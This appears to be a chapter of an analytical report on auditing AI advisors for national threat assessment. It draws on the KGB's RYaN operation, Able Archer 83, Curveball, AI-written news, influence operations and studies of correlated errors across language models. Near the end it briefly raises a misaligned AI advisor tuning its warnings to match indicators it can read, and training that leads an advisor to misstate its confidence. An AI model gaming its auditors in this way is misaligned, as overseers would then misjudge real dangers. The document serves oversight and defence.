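In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without a computer. Its model contained about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

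KGB analysts fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The reading by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

The Politburo reportedly received updates based on the model about once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Board repeats a claim that the Soviet Union would then have attacked first within a few weeks. But it found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the score, and it could not tell how much the model influenced Soviet leaders.

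The Board never saw the individual elements or their weights, and a score like this depends heavily on the weights. In an invented example, the Soviet Union has 80 percent of American military strength, 40 percent of its economic strength and 30 percent of its technological strength. Weighting these at 50, 30 and 20 percent gives a score of 58 (40 + 12 + 6), which is almost safe, while weighting them at 30, 40 and 30 percent gives 49 (24 + 16 + 9). This 9-point difference is larger than the gap between the 1984 reading and the critical threshold.

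### How weakness became danger

The model measured relative strength, which does not show whether the stronger side intends to attack. KGB analysts filled this gap by assuming that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. A stagnating Soviet economy would therefore appear in the model as a growing danger of war.

In an invented example, Soviet power starts at 60 and grows by 2 percent a year, while American power starts at 100 and grows by 4 percent. After 15 years the Soviet score, measured as a percentage of American power, has fallen from 60 to about 45. That is most of the way to the critical threshold, even if nobody in Washington has considered an attack.

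There was some evidence against the assumption. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union. Even Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, one of the most alarmed Soviet commanders, wrote in September 1983 that a country under nuclear attack would always have enough weapons left to retaliate.

In the opening equation (alarm = tension + inflation + noise), the assumption added inflation that grew as the Soviet Union fell behind. Better data could not have fixed this, because the KGB could have measured every factory and missile perfectly and still misjudged American intentions. An AI advisor could learn a similar assumption from its training data without anyone writing it down, which would make it harder to find.

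The Soviet Union did have reasons to feel vulnerable. American computer simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their military objectives. Those 1,500 or so warheads would still have been more than enough to destroy the largest American cities, but Soviet military doctrine held that whichever side struck first would have an overwhelming advantage. The Board also suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

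American forces had also been behaving provocatively. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) describes flights straight towards Soviet airspace that turned back at the last minute. In 1981 an allied fleet of 83 ships passed undetected through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. In April 1983 US Navy aircraft practised a bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Pacific. Fischer, a former CIA officer, suggests that these operations may help to explain RYaN, but his evidence is mainly the timing. The flights began in February 1981, and the KGB launched RYaN that May.

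Some Soviet alarm was therefore a reasonable response to evidence, and some came from error. For example, Warsaw Pact sources gave the new American Pershing II missile's range as 2,500 km, enough to hit Moscow from West Germany. Its actual range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow.

### Cars at the White House

The KGB leadership announced RYaN at a conference of senior officers, where the agency's chairman, Yuri Andropov, declared that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Officers abroad received their first instructions that November. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) is a later and much more detailed catalogue of what to look for. It includes:

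- an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House
- former presidents arriving in Washington
- officials returning early from vacation or leaving a dinner unexpectedly
- government employees working in the evenings and on Sundays
- more anti-Soviet propaganda
- troops staying at training areas under the pretext of an exercise

Many of these signs would also appear during a budget dispute or a crisis elsewhere in the world. But the list made some sense, since a government preparing for war would probably hold more meetings and keep people at work late. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces a collection of files on RYaN from the Stasi, the East German security ministry. Jones, a nuclear historian, thinks the full catalogue makes the operation look more rational than earlier accounts did. He mentions US Army training material suggesting that an observer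 could have predicted the 1991 attack on Iraq from pizza deliveries to the Pentagon.

Fischer is less impressed and considers the approach out of date, because it relied on detecting the slow, visible preparations that countries had needed before nuclear weapons. He suspects that its designers were thinking of Germany's surprise invasion in 1941. They also assumed that the West would prepare as the Warsaw Pact would, for instance by stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle on a large scale.

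The catalogue contained 292 indicators, and in 1986 the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch reported covering 226 of them (77 percent) to some degree. That figure measures only how much the Stasi was watching. Fischer points out that it is unclear whether those 226 indicators suggested war or peace. The files also do not show how many positive signs would have amounted to a warning. The KGB had set thresholds for its score of Soviet power, but it seems never to have ranked or weighted the indicators.

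Neither the KGB nor the Stasi had an agent who could report an American decision to attack. They did have well-placed agents at NATO headquarters, who supplied details of the alliance's crisis-management plans. NATO had designed those plans to give it time to defend itself against a Warsaw Pact attack, but both services concluded that NATO could also use them to launch an attack. When analysts can interpret even defensive plans as a sign of aggression, almost nothing they learn can reduce their alarm.

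### Reports that Moscow had asked for

Much of what outsiders know about the KGB's London station comes from Oleg Gordievsky, an officer there who secretly worked for the British and fled to Britain in 1985. He said KGB officers had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it. Their reports then alarmed headquarters, which asked for more. Gordievsky is only one witness, but Jones notes that KGB annual reports and files from several Eastern European countries help support his account of the operation.

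In February 1983 Moscow ordered the London station to report every two weeks, even if it had nothing new. This could have been a useful safeguard, because headquarters needs to hear about quiet weeks as well as worrying ones. But according to the Board, the station often failed to submit these reports, and some of those it sent were alarmist. None of the London officers working on RYaN believed an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and thought the station might be partly to blame.

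In March 1984 the station's chief ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The information came from a British newspaper, but the station sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked strategically important. That month a junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report about cruise missiles. The station also passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, because Moscow had asked for evidence of blood drives. Headquarters singled out this report for praise.

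Hospitals also need blood in peacetime, so a single donor campaign means little unless the observer knows how often such campaigns normally happen. The London reports usually lacked that context and rarely named a specific source.

Headquarters also sent its own interpretations back to the people collecting the evidence. It once told its officers in London that a NATO document on improving communications in a crisis was a significant sign of preparations for an attack. An officer who read this would be more likely to see other routine improvements the same way.

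Suppose, with invented numbers, that a KGB officer in London comes across 40 ordinary events a month that match something on the list. Before RYaN he reports 2 of them, and after repeated requests from Moscow he reports 12. Headquarters now sees six times as many warning signs, though nothing in London has changed. It mistakes an increase caused by its own requests for a rise in tension.

An auditor could have tested for this by having the officers apply the same list to a few months before 1981, using old newspapers and station records. If those months had just as many blood drives and late meetings, Moscow's requests would have caused the increase in reports. The auditor could also have asked the officers privately what they believed. That would be harder with an AI advisor, because the training that encourages it to produce alarming reports may also affect how confident it says it is in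 them.

### Doubts at the top

In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence service, met Markus Wolf, who ran foreign intelligence for the Stasi. Shapkin complained of "the problem of not getting deceived" by faulty indicators, and called clear-headedness about RYaN a "mandatory requirement". Wolf added in his notes that analysts had to keep asking "whether certain developments actually constitute a crisis or not". In his 1997 memoir, Wolf dismissed the whole effort as a "burdensome waste of time". The notes are better evidence of what he thought in 1984, because he wrote them at the time.

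The KGB responded to these problems mainly by expanding the operation. It created a new division with 300 posts and had officers monitor the indicators around the clock. This could help it collect and process reports faster, but it would not stop officers from reporting things they didn't believe.

Accounts differ on when the fear faded. The Board concluded that the sense of urgency was disappearing by mid-1984. When an officer visiting from London tried to discuss RYaN with a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend replied with "a strong Russian expletive". Fischer objects that the KGB was expanding RYaN at the time. Both could be right, since an organisation can keep growing after its members stop believing in its purpose.

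RYaN continued until at least April 1989. One monthly summary from 1987, titled as a report on indicators of a sudden nuclear attack, covered NATO's elimination of some of its nuclear missiles. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, called the operation "window dressing" and said it amounted to regular reports that no country was about to drop nuclear bombs. His description suggests some of RYaN's output was not alarming, though he may have been thinking of its later years.

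### American analysts and the Soviet fear

In May and August 1984, the US intelligence agencies completed two joint assessments, called Special National Intelligence Estimates, of what the Soviet talk of war meant. In both, they concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that the war talk was largely propaganda. The analysts thought Moscow wanted to stop the deployment of American missiles in Europe and hurt President Ronald Reagan's chances of reelection.

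The suspicion was reasonable, because Moscow did want to stop the missiles. But the analysts were very confident, even though they admitted in the May estimate that they had inadequate information about the Soviet leaders' state of mind. They also inferred too much from missing evidence. When they had no evidence about a Soviet unit's readiness, they apparently assumed that it had not increased.

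In June 1984, however, CIA director William Casey sent Reagan a memorandum arguing that the Soviet fear was more credible because the Soviet Union had taken expensive steps in response. These included converting tractor factories to make tanks and ending the army's help with the harvest, as it had done in 1968 before invading Czechoslovakia.

Reagan reportedly found the memorandum alarming. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. But the Soviets didn't know that, and they could be sincerely afraid even if they were wrong about American plans. An auditor could make the same mistake by assuming that because an alarm is inflated, officials won't act on it.

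The analysts had also not compared Soviet military activity with what American forces were doing at the same time, which Fischer notes they acknowledged in the May estimate. Without that comparison, they might have mistaken a reaction to an American exercise for an unprovoked move or one staged for effect. Making the comparison would have been difficult because some American operations were secret and commanders had considerable freedom in running exercises. In 1990 the Board criticised a 1988 estimate for the same omission. The Board thought a systematic comparison would be very useful but did not make one itself.

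The Board judged the 1984 estimates overconfident and said the analysts had explained away facts that didn't fit. It wanted them to set out several possible explanations and the risk of wrongly rejecting each. The Board had the benefit of hindsight, as well as Gordievsky's account and other intelligence that the analysts had lacked. The chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which oversees such estimates, argued in 1989 that the failure "was not grave", because the analysts had said that Moscow was not preparing for a military confrontation, and none occurred.

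The agencies were slow to correct the record. They accepted in a 1988 estimate that Soviet leaders had been worried, but they put this in a tightly restricted annex not meant for policymakers. In a more widely distributed estimate that December, they repeated some of their old doubts.

### How dangerous was Able Archer 83?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise tested new procedures and simulated moving NATO forces from normal readiness to a general alert. Officials told the Board that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

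The Soviet military reacted more strongly than it had to earlier Able Archer exercises. It put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and used helicopters to move nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. It also suspended most other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. On 8 or 9 November, according to Gordievsky, Moscow told its stations in Western Europe that American bases had gone on alert, which was false.

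The Board had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried. It thought the situation could have become extremely dangerous if coincidences or faulty intelligence had led them to mistake the exercise for a real attack. One of its best arguments is that Soviet commanders ordered many of the measures to be carried out secretly, which they would have had less reason to do if they had only wanted to frighten the West.

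Historians still disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war. Schaefer notes that some rank it second only to the Cuban Missile Crisis, while others see far less danger. Fischer concluded in 1997 that the Soviet fear was real, but he later wrote that he and other commentators had been "mesmerized" by the stark tone of the KGB cables and Gordievsky's accounts. He now describes the Soviets as nervous but not terrified.

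He points to what Soviet leaders said in private. In July 1981, two months after launching RYaN, Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one, though he added that he might be wrong. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that he didn't think the United States would dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason. These remarks make it harder to believe that the whole leadership expected an attack. But both men spoke months or years before Able Archer, so their remarks don't show what anyone thought during the exercise.

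There are other grounds for caution. American intelligence detected no large-scale preparations for war, although the Board questioned whether it would have noticed them. The pause in flights also overlapped with a Soviet public holiday. The evidence is fairly strong that parts of the Soviet military took precautions against an attack, but much weaker that the Politburo came close to ordering an attack of its own.

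American commanders did not know how worried the Soviets might be. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe, learned of the increased Soviet alert and recommended that American forces not raise their own readiness. The Board called this a fortunate decision made in ignorance, because an American alert could have seemed to confirm the attack the Soviets feared.

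A RYaN summary from November 1983 might help settle the dispute, but nobody has found one. In the summary that covers Able Archer 87, Soviet intelligence officers correctly wrote that NATO had only simulated the change from peace to war.

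## How can separate indicators repeat the same AI-generated error?

Newspaper counts, an event dataset, a prediction market and a second intelligence agency could all repeat the same mistake. An auditor who distrusts any single indicator might collect all four to see whether they agree. If they all point to growing danger, the advisor's alarm will look well supported even if it rests on that mistake.

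Common-mode contamination means that one source of error enters several indicators at once, so their agreement proves little. Engineers worry about the same problem in backup systems, such as a power plant's two cooling pumps. If one pump breaks, the other can take over, but a single power failure stops both if they share an electrical supply. The KGB's reports from London had a common cause of this kind because officers sent many of them at Moscow's request.

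### How a leak changes the estimate

The opening example assumed a clean indicator, one that none of the advisor's inflation had reached. If some of it has, the indicator follows a different equation:

indicator = tension + *c* × inflation + noise

Here *c* is the share of the inflation that the indicator picks up, from 0 for a clean indicator to 1 for one that picks up all of it.

In the example, the alarm rose by 30 points and the indicator by 10. Ignoring noise, the first figure is the change in tension plus the rise in inflation, and the second is the change in tension plus *c* times the rise in inflation. Subtracting the second from the first gives

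rise in inflation = 20 / (1 − *c*)

| *c* | Rise in inflation | Change in tension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | +10 |
| 1/3 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | −10 |
| 0.75 | 80 | −50 |

Every row is consistent with the same readings. If half of the inflation leaked, relations between the two states were improving, but an auditor who assumed the indicator was clean reported that they had worsened. The last row is impossible if actual tension started at 40, because tension can't fall below zero, but that only rules out very large leaks.

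If *c* is 1, the alarm and the indicator rise by the same amount, apart from noise, whatever the mix of tension and inflation. Comparing them therefore can't show how much of the rise comes from each.

A leak also magnifies random errors. With *c* at 0.5, the original estimate of 20 points doubles to 40, and its typical error doubles from 10 to 20. An auditor who overlooks a leak will underestimate any rise in inflation, so leaks lead to missed inflation rather than wrongful discounts.

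The auditor could estimate *c* roughly from past mistakes. Suppose an error that investigators traced to the advisor raised its alarm by 10 points, and the news index rose by the equivalent of 2 points before anyone corrected the story. Then *c* was about 0.2. Real cases with enough detail would be rare, and the leak would be much larger for a warning that officials repeat on television than for one that stays secret.

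### What ten indicators are worth

Adding more indicators helps much less when their errors are related. If *n* indicators have errors of the same typical size, and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two, then their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent indicators. Ten indicators with unrelated errors count as ten. If *r* is 0.5, they are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Collecting a hundred would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which in this case is 2.

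If each indicator is typically wrong by 5 points, the average of ten independent indicators is typically wrong by 1.6 points, and the average of ten whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.5 is typically wrong by 3.7.

To measure *r*, the correlation between the indicators' errors, the auditor would need to know the true level of tension. Checking how closely the indicators move together isn't enough, because good indicators move together when tension changes. In practice, the auditor has to estimate *r* from past episodes that historians now understand, or guess it from how far the indicators' sources overlap.

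Even with the right *r*, the formula can overstate how reliable the indicators are together. It assumes that shared errors are as likely to lower the indicators as to raise them. If a false story raises all ten by 5 points, their average is 5 points too high, and adding more indicators with the same flaw won't reduce the error.

### AI-written news

News indices and event datasets can pick up an AI system's error directly if the system wrote some of the articles they use. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 9.1 percent of them as partly or wholly AI-written.

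The share was lower for the articles that matter most to an auditor. It was 4.3 percent for articles about conflict and war, 1.7 percent at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, and 0.7 percent for news articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal.

AI-written articles therefore probably still distorted the Geopolitical Risk index, which counts articles in ten newspapers, only slightly in 2025. If 1.7 percent of its matching articles were AI-written, and none of those would have matched had a person written them, an index that should have stood at 100 would have stood at 101.7. On the same pessimistic assumption, an index drawn from every newspaper in the sample would have been about 4.5 percent too high. GDELT, which monitors far more outlets, is more exposed to AI-written articles.

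AI-written articles can harm an index when they contain invented content. Many do no harm, because an accurate report of a missile test counts the same whoever wrote it. Russell and colleagues found made-up claims in 41 percent of the articles that Pangram flagged as AI-generated. They also checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only 7 disclosed using AI, so an auditor can't remove such articles by looking for a disclosure.

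Two of the study's researchers developed Pangram, which is a reason for some caution. But other researchers found that it wrongly flags only about 0.08 percent of human text, far too little to explain these results. The bigger problem is that the figures are more than a year old, and AI use in newspapers may have grown since.

An auditor who turns to local-language media for fresh evidence would be unwise to assume that it is free of AI text. In the same sample, Pangram flagged 31 percent of articles in languages other than English, compared with 8 percent of those in English. Most of the flagged foreign-language articles came from Spanish-language papers in the United States, so the 31 percent figure is weak evidence about the press in Asia or the Middle East.

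### Invented journalists and altered videos

Some operators plant articles in real outlets. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts originating in Iran whose users had invented seven American or Western journalists. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, they used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles. A researcher who treated each byline or outlet as a separate source would have mistaken a single operation for seven journalists or about a dozen publications.

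The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) adds that the outlets were small to medium-sized and the articles became more frequent after the war began. Planted coverage therefore rose alongside real tension, and an auditor could not have told them apart by timing alone.

OpenAI also described a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America. Its local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. They interviewed regional experts and wrote reports in good faith, so an AI-text detector would probably have passed much of their work. OpenAI thinks the campaign led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. But the operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for, so it is hard to know how much they achieved.

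Planted articles can make a war seem either more or less likely. These cases show that one operator can reach many outlets, but an auditor can't tell from them whether an index will overstate or understate the risk of war.

Fabricated recordings can spread in the same way. During the India-Pakistan clash in May 2025, a manipulated video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Several Indian news outlets reported it as real, so an event dataset could have counted the supposed loss once for each outlet. People also passed off video game clips as combat footage, which doesn't require AI.

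Social media offers a cheaper way for one group to pose as many people. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* relays a New York Times report about an Iranian campaign of AI accounts that posed as ordinary Americans and had about 80,000 followers. The campaign aimed to change what journalists and politicians believed about public opinion. If such a campaign made Americans seem more afraid of war than they were, the same error could appear in a social media index, a newspaper's account of the national mood and a politician's speech.

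### When officials repeat the advisor

When officials repeat an AI advisor's mistaken warning to reporters, the resulting articles can also raise a news index. If the advisor then reads those articles, it may treat them as new evidence for its warning, a problem intelligence officers call circular reporting.

In an invented example, an advisor overstates the danger by 10 points. Officials' remarks pass half of that to the news index, which rises by 5. The advisor gives the news some weight and raises its alarm by 40 percent of the index's rise, which is 2 points. Half of that reaches the index, and so on. The advisor's total inflation is

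10 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 12.5

The loop adds only 2.5 points because each round is a fifth the size of the one before. If both shares were 0.9, the total would be about 53. But even a weak loop does some damage, because the advisor can cite newspapers to support a claim that originally came from the advisor.

Ordinary retelling can also make one incident look like two. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay that mentions the false report about the Chinese ship, but its headline presents the episode as news. The essay is apparently *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026), which TIME published about seven weeks after CNN broke the story. An event dataset could count the HeadTopics article as a second near-confrontation in November.

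### A hundred reports from one defector

Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before they had chatbots. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He cited an eyewitness and said other sources had corroborated the account.

In 2005 a presidential commission reported that virtually all the intelligence on these laboratories had come from that eyewitness, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had made it up. American officials had circulated almost 100 reports based on what he told German intelligence. One of the corroborating sources was also a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned about this second source in 2002 but did not withdraw his reporting, and other analysts kept using it.

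If a hundred reports are all based on one man's invention, the correlation between their errors is 1 and the formula counts them as a single report. Analysts could have discovered the problem sooner by questioning Curveball themselves, but the Germans were reluctant to give the Americans access to him. Intelligence services have good reasons to protect their sources, but this secrecy makes it easy for two agencies to rely on the same person without knowing it.

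### The map that settled a bet

In November 2025, a single change to a map decided a bet on the war in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the front line. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the map briefly showed a false Russian advance in the city of Myrnohrad just as Polymarket, a prediction market, was about to settle a bet on that advance.

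The terms of the bet, reproduced in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, made this possible. Russia would count as having captured a particular intersection if any part of it was red on ISW's map by the deadline, even if Russia later lost it. Traders' knowledge of the battle therefore affected the price only if it helped them predict how the map would be coloured.

Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that $1.3 million was at stake, with possible profits of up to 33,000 percent. Polymarket paid the winners, and the advance had disappeared from the map by the next morning. ISW called the edit unauthorised and said it had removed the change before the next day's work began. Two days after the edit disappeared, ISW took a researcher's name off its website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the researcher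 had been fired, but ISW did not confirm this. Nobody has publicly proved who made the edit or why. 404 Media says the map was changed on the morning of 15 November, but ISW says it happened that night.

An auditor who treated the map and the market as two indicators would have seen them agree, but only because the market relied on the map. ISW intends its maps for lawmakers, the military and the press, so the same edit could also have reached a newspaper, an event dataset and an AI advisor within hours, though there is no evidence that it did.

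Comparing rival maps could have exposed the problem. In late October, shortly before another bet was settled, ISW's map showed that Russia had taken a railway in the city of Kupiansk. Two other maps, Deep State and Liveuamap, showed no such advance. The discrepancy is weak evidence of cheating, because mapmakers often disagree in good faith about a front line, but it would have given an auditor a reason to look for the original evidence.

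### Do different models make different mistakes?

Government agencies that use the same AI model could make the same error. Yarhi-Milo, who has studied how leaders and intelligence services judge an adversary's intentions, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". In the essay that HeadTopics summarises, the author expects the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the military services to rely on the same foundation models, the large general-purpose systems from which developers build more specialised tools. The agencies' assessments might then agree because they came from the same models and overlapping data, which the author calls "synthetic consensus".

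An obvious response is to give each agency a model from a different company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how much this would help. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
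| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often than others did. But more accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. With better models, an auditor will have fewer errors to worry about, but a second model may be less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

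Random choice is a fairly low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably choose those more often too. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment using 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately to do the same job. They ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some cases were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places. A secretive leader's intentions are also hard to judge, so AI models might misjudge them in the same way even if their developers had used entirely different training data.

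The third test by Kim and colleagues is closer to threat assessment because the models had to make a judgement. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers treated the difference between a model's rating and a person's as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. If errors in threat assessments were equally correlated, ten agencies using ten different models would provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent agencies.

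The real figure could be lower because rating résumés is subjective. Whenever the human rater was too harsh or too generous, every model that judged the résumé correctly appeared to make the same error. No one seems to have published a similar measurement for threat assessments.

Shared errors are also a problem for an auditor who asks one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the weaker models got too much credit, because a wrong answer was marked correct if both models had made the same mistake.

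Models sometimes disagree in useful ways. *Geopolitical Parallax* (Yavuz, Kabir and Özkan, 2025) compared Chinese and Western models that convert text into numbers for other software to analyse. Software using the Western models rated the same articles about Palestine as more likely to be subjective, by about 11 percentage points on average. But an AI system wrote the articles for the experiment, and the comparison can't show which models were right. A US agency is unlikely to run a Chinese model on its secret reports on China, although an auditor could use one on public material.

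### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is to trace each indicator back to the person or sensor that first observed the event, and to count origins instead of reports. This would have reduced Curveball's hundred reports to one source and the seven invented journalists to one operation. Tracing takes a lot of work, but an auditor can check a sample. If an indicator contained 200 hostile incidents a month and each took half an hour to trace, a full check would take 100 hours, while a random sample of 40 would take 20. If a tenth of the incidents were fabricated, the sample would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one fabrication, though the auditor would still have to recognise it as false.

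Agencies can make tracing easier by recording which model and version they used, how they prompted it and how they checked the result, as Carvão and Adler recommend in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*. These records take little effort to keep, and without them an auditor may not know that two agencies used the same model.

A record of the model won't help much if the advisor combines all its evidence into one number. The essay summarised by HeadTopics gives the example of an AI system that gives President Obama a 63.7 percent probability that Osama bin Laden is in a compound in Pakistan. The figure would hide both its sources and the disagreements among Obama's advisers. If a second agency's system gave 61 percent, nobody could tell from the two numbers whether both depended on the same intercepted phone call. Requiring a list of sources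 with every estimate would solve this, but it would expose sensitive sources to more people.

Physical sensors avoid the problem of repeated text. Seismometers in many countries record a nuclear test, so anyone faking one would have to alter readings held by several governments. Radar and satellites can confirm that ships and aircraft have moved. But sensor networks are expensive, and they can't record what a leader intends. The auditor also needs the raw readings and somebody who can interpret them without the advisor's help.

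Another option is to use only sources that exclude AI text, such as official records or in-person interviews. This would be difficult with newspapers. Russell and colleagues looked for AI policies at 200 newspapers that had published flagged articles and found that 186 had no public policy, 12 allowed AI and 2 prohibited it. Pangram had flagged an article in each of the two that prohibited it, the New York Post and the Michigan Daily, a student newspaper. A ban on AI text would also miss articles in which a human journalist accurately quotes an official repeating an AI advisor's mistake.

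The hand-compiled list of serious acts and the panel of forecasters who work without AI are less likely to repeat an AI-generated error, because the auditor chooses the people and can limit what they read. These people would still rely partly on the news. The auditor could require them to find two reports with separate origins before recording a serious incident, but they would then miss some real incidents that only one witness saw, and record others late.

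The last defence is to withhold some indicators from the AI advisor. The advisor can't copy an indicator it can't read, and a misaligned advisor would find it harder to adjust its warnings to match. But the same false news story can still introduce an error into both the advisor's assessment and the indicator.

Withholding evidence from the advisor makes its assessments worse. Officials may accept that in a quiet year, but in a crisis they will want the advisor to have all the evidence, and they might be right. But once the advisor has read the indicator, the auditor can no longer treat the indicator as separate from the advisor, and will need a new one with its own reference period.

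## Can a false alarm create a real danger?

The opening equation left out any effect of the alarm on tension, which is reasonable as long as no one acts on the warning. But officials who believe it may put troops on alert or send ships. The adversary can see the ships but not the warning that prompted them, and if it responds with measures of its own, the danger of war rises. An auditor who reviews the case later may then find plenty of real evidence for a threat that did not exist when the AI advisor first reported it.

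### How one state's protection threatens another

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder who bars the windows alarms only burglars, but states rarely have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid another country's coast or cut off its colonies. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but points out that the Germans knew Britain could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

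The security dilemma is worse for states that might not survive a first attack. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong neighbours and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs. An AI advisor's false alarm is likewise most dangerous when leaders think they have no time to check it.

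An assessment can also push a state towards confrontation by leaving out an option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He did not mention the possibility that neither would. An auditor could find every fact in such a document accurate and still miss the bias.

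### Two models with opposite advice

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out two accounts of how states blunder into war. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, from a course on American foreign policy, summarises both.

In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival, hoping it will behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first state decides that it was too mild and punishes harder, until a minor dispute becomes an intense confrontation. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions, hoping for the same result. The rival concludes that threats work, so it demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and pushes beyond what the first state will tolerate.

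| | Rival wants only security | Rival wants to expand |
|---|---|---|
| **Threats and more arms** | Frighten the rival and start a spiral | May deter it |
| **Concessions** | May calm it | Invite further demands |

The policy that follows from each model therefore leads to war in the other. The choice depends mainly on what the rival wants, which is what a threat assessment is supposed to judge. The handout adds that how the rival sees itself also matters. Some aggressors sincerely believe they are the injured party, and threatening them may be more dangerous than threatening an aggressor who is knowingly testing for weakness.

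Leaders often misjudge a rival because they assume it knows they are peaceful. They then reason that only a state planning aggression would object to their weapons, so any objection looks like proof of guilt. Jervis's example is from 1949, when the US Senate was considering the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. An AI advisor that automatically counted every protest against its own government's deployments as a hostile act would make the same mistake.

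Underestimating a hostile state can be just as serious a mistake as exaggerating a threat. Many people in Britain believed that the First World War had grown out of avoidable hostility, and Jervis thinks this predisposed the British to treat Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate. An AI advisor that exaggerates an expansionist state's hostility may even push officials towards a sensible policy, though for bad reasons, but the same exaggeration about a frightened state could start a spiral of mutual hostility.

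Correcting the advisor would not prevent every spiral. In *Three Types of Spirals*, MIT's Stephen Van Evera defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds on itself and distinguishes spirals that arise from the security dilemma from those fed by misperception. Two governments with perfectly accurate assessments could still frighten each other, because the weapons they fear are real.

### Richardson's arms race

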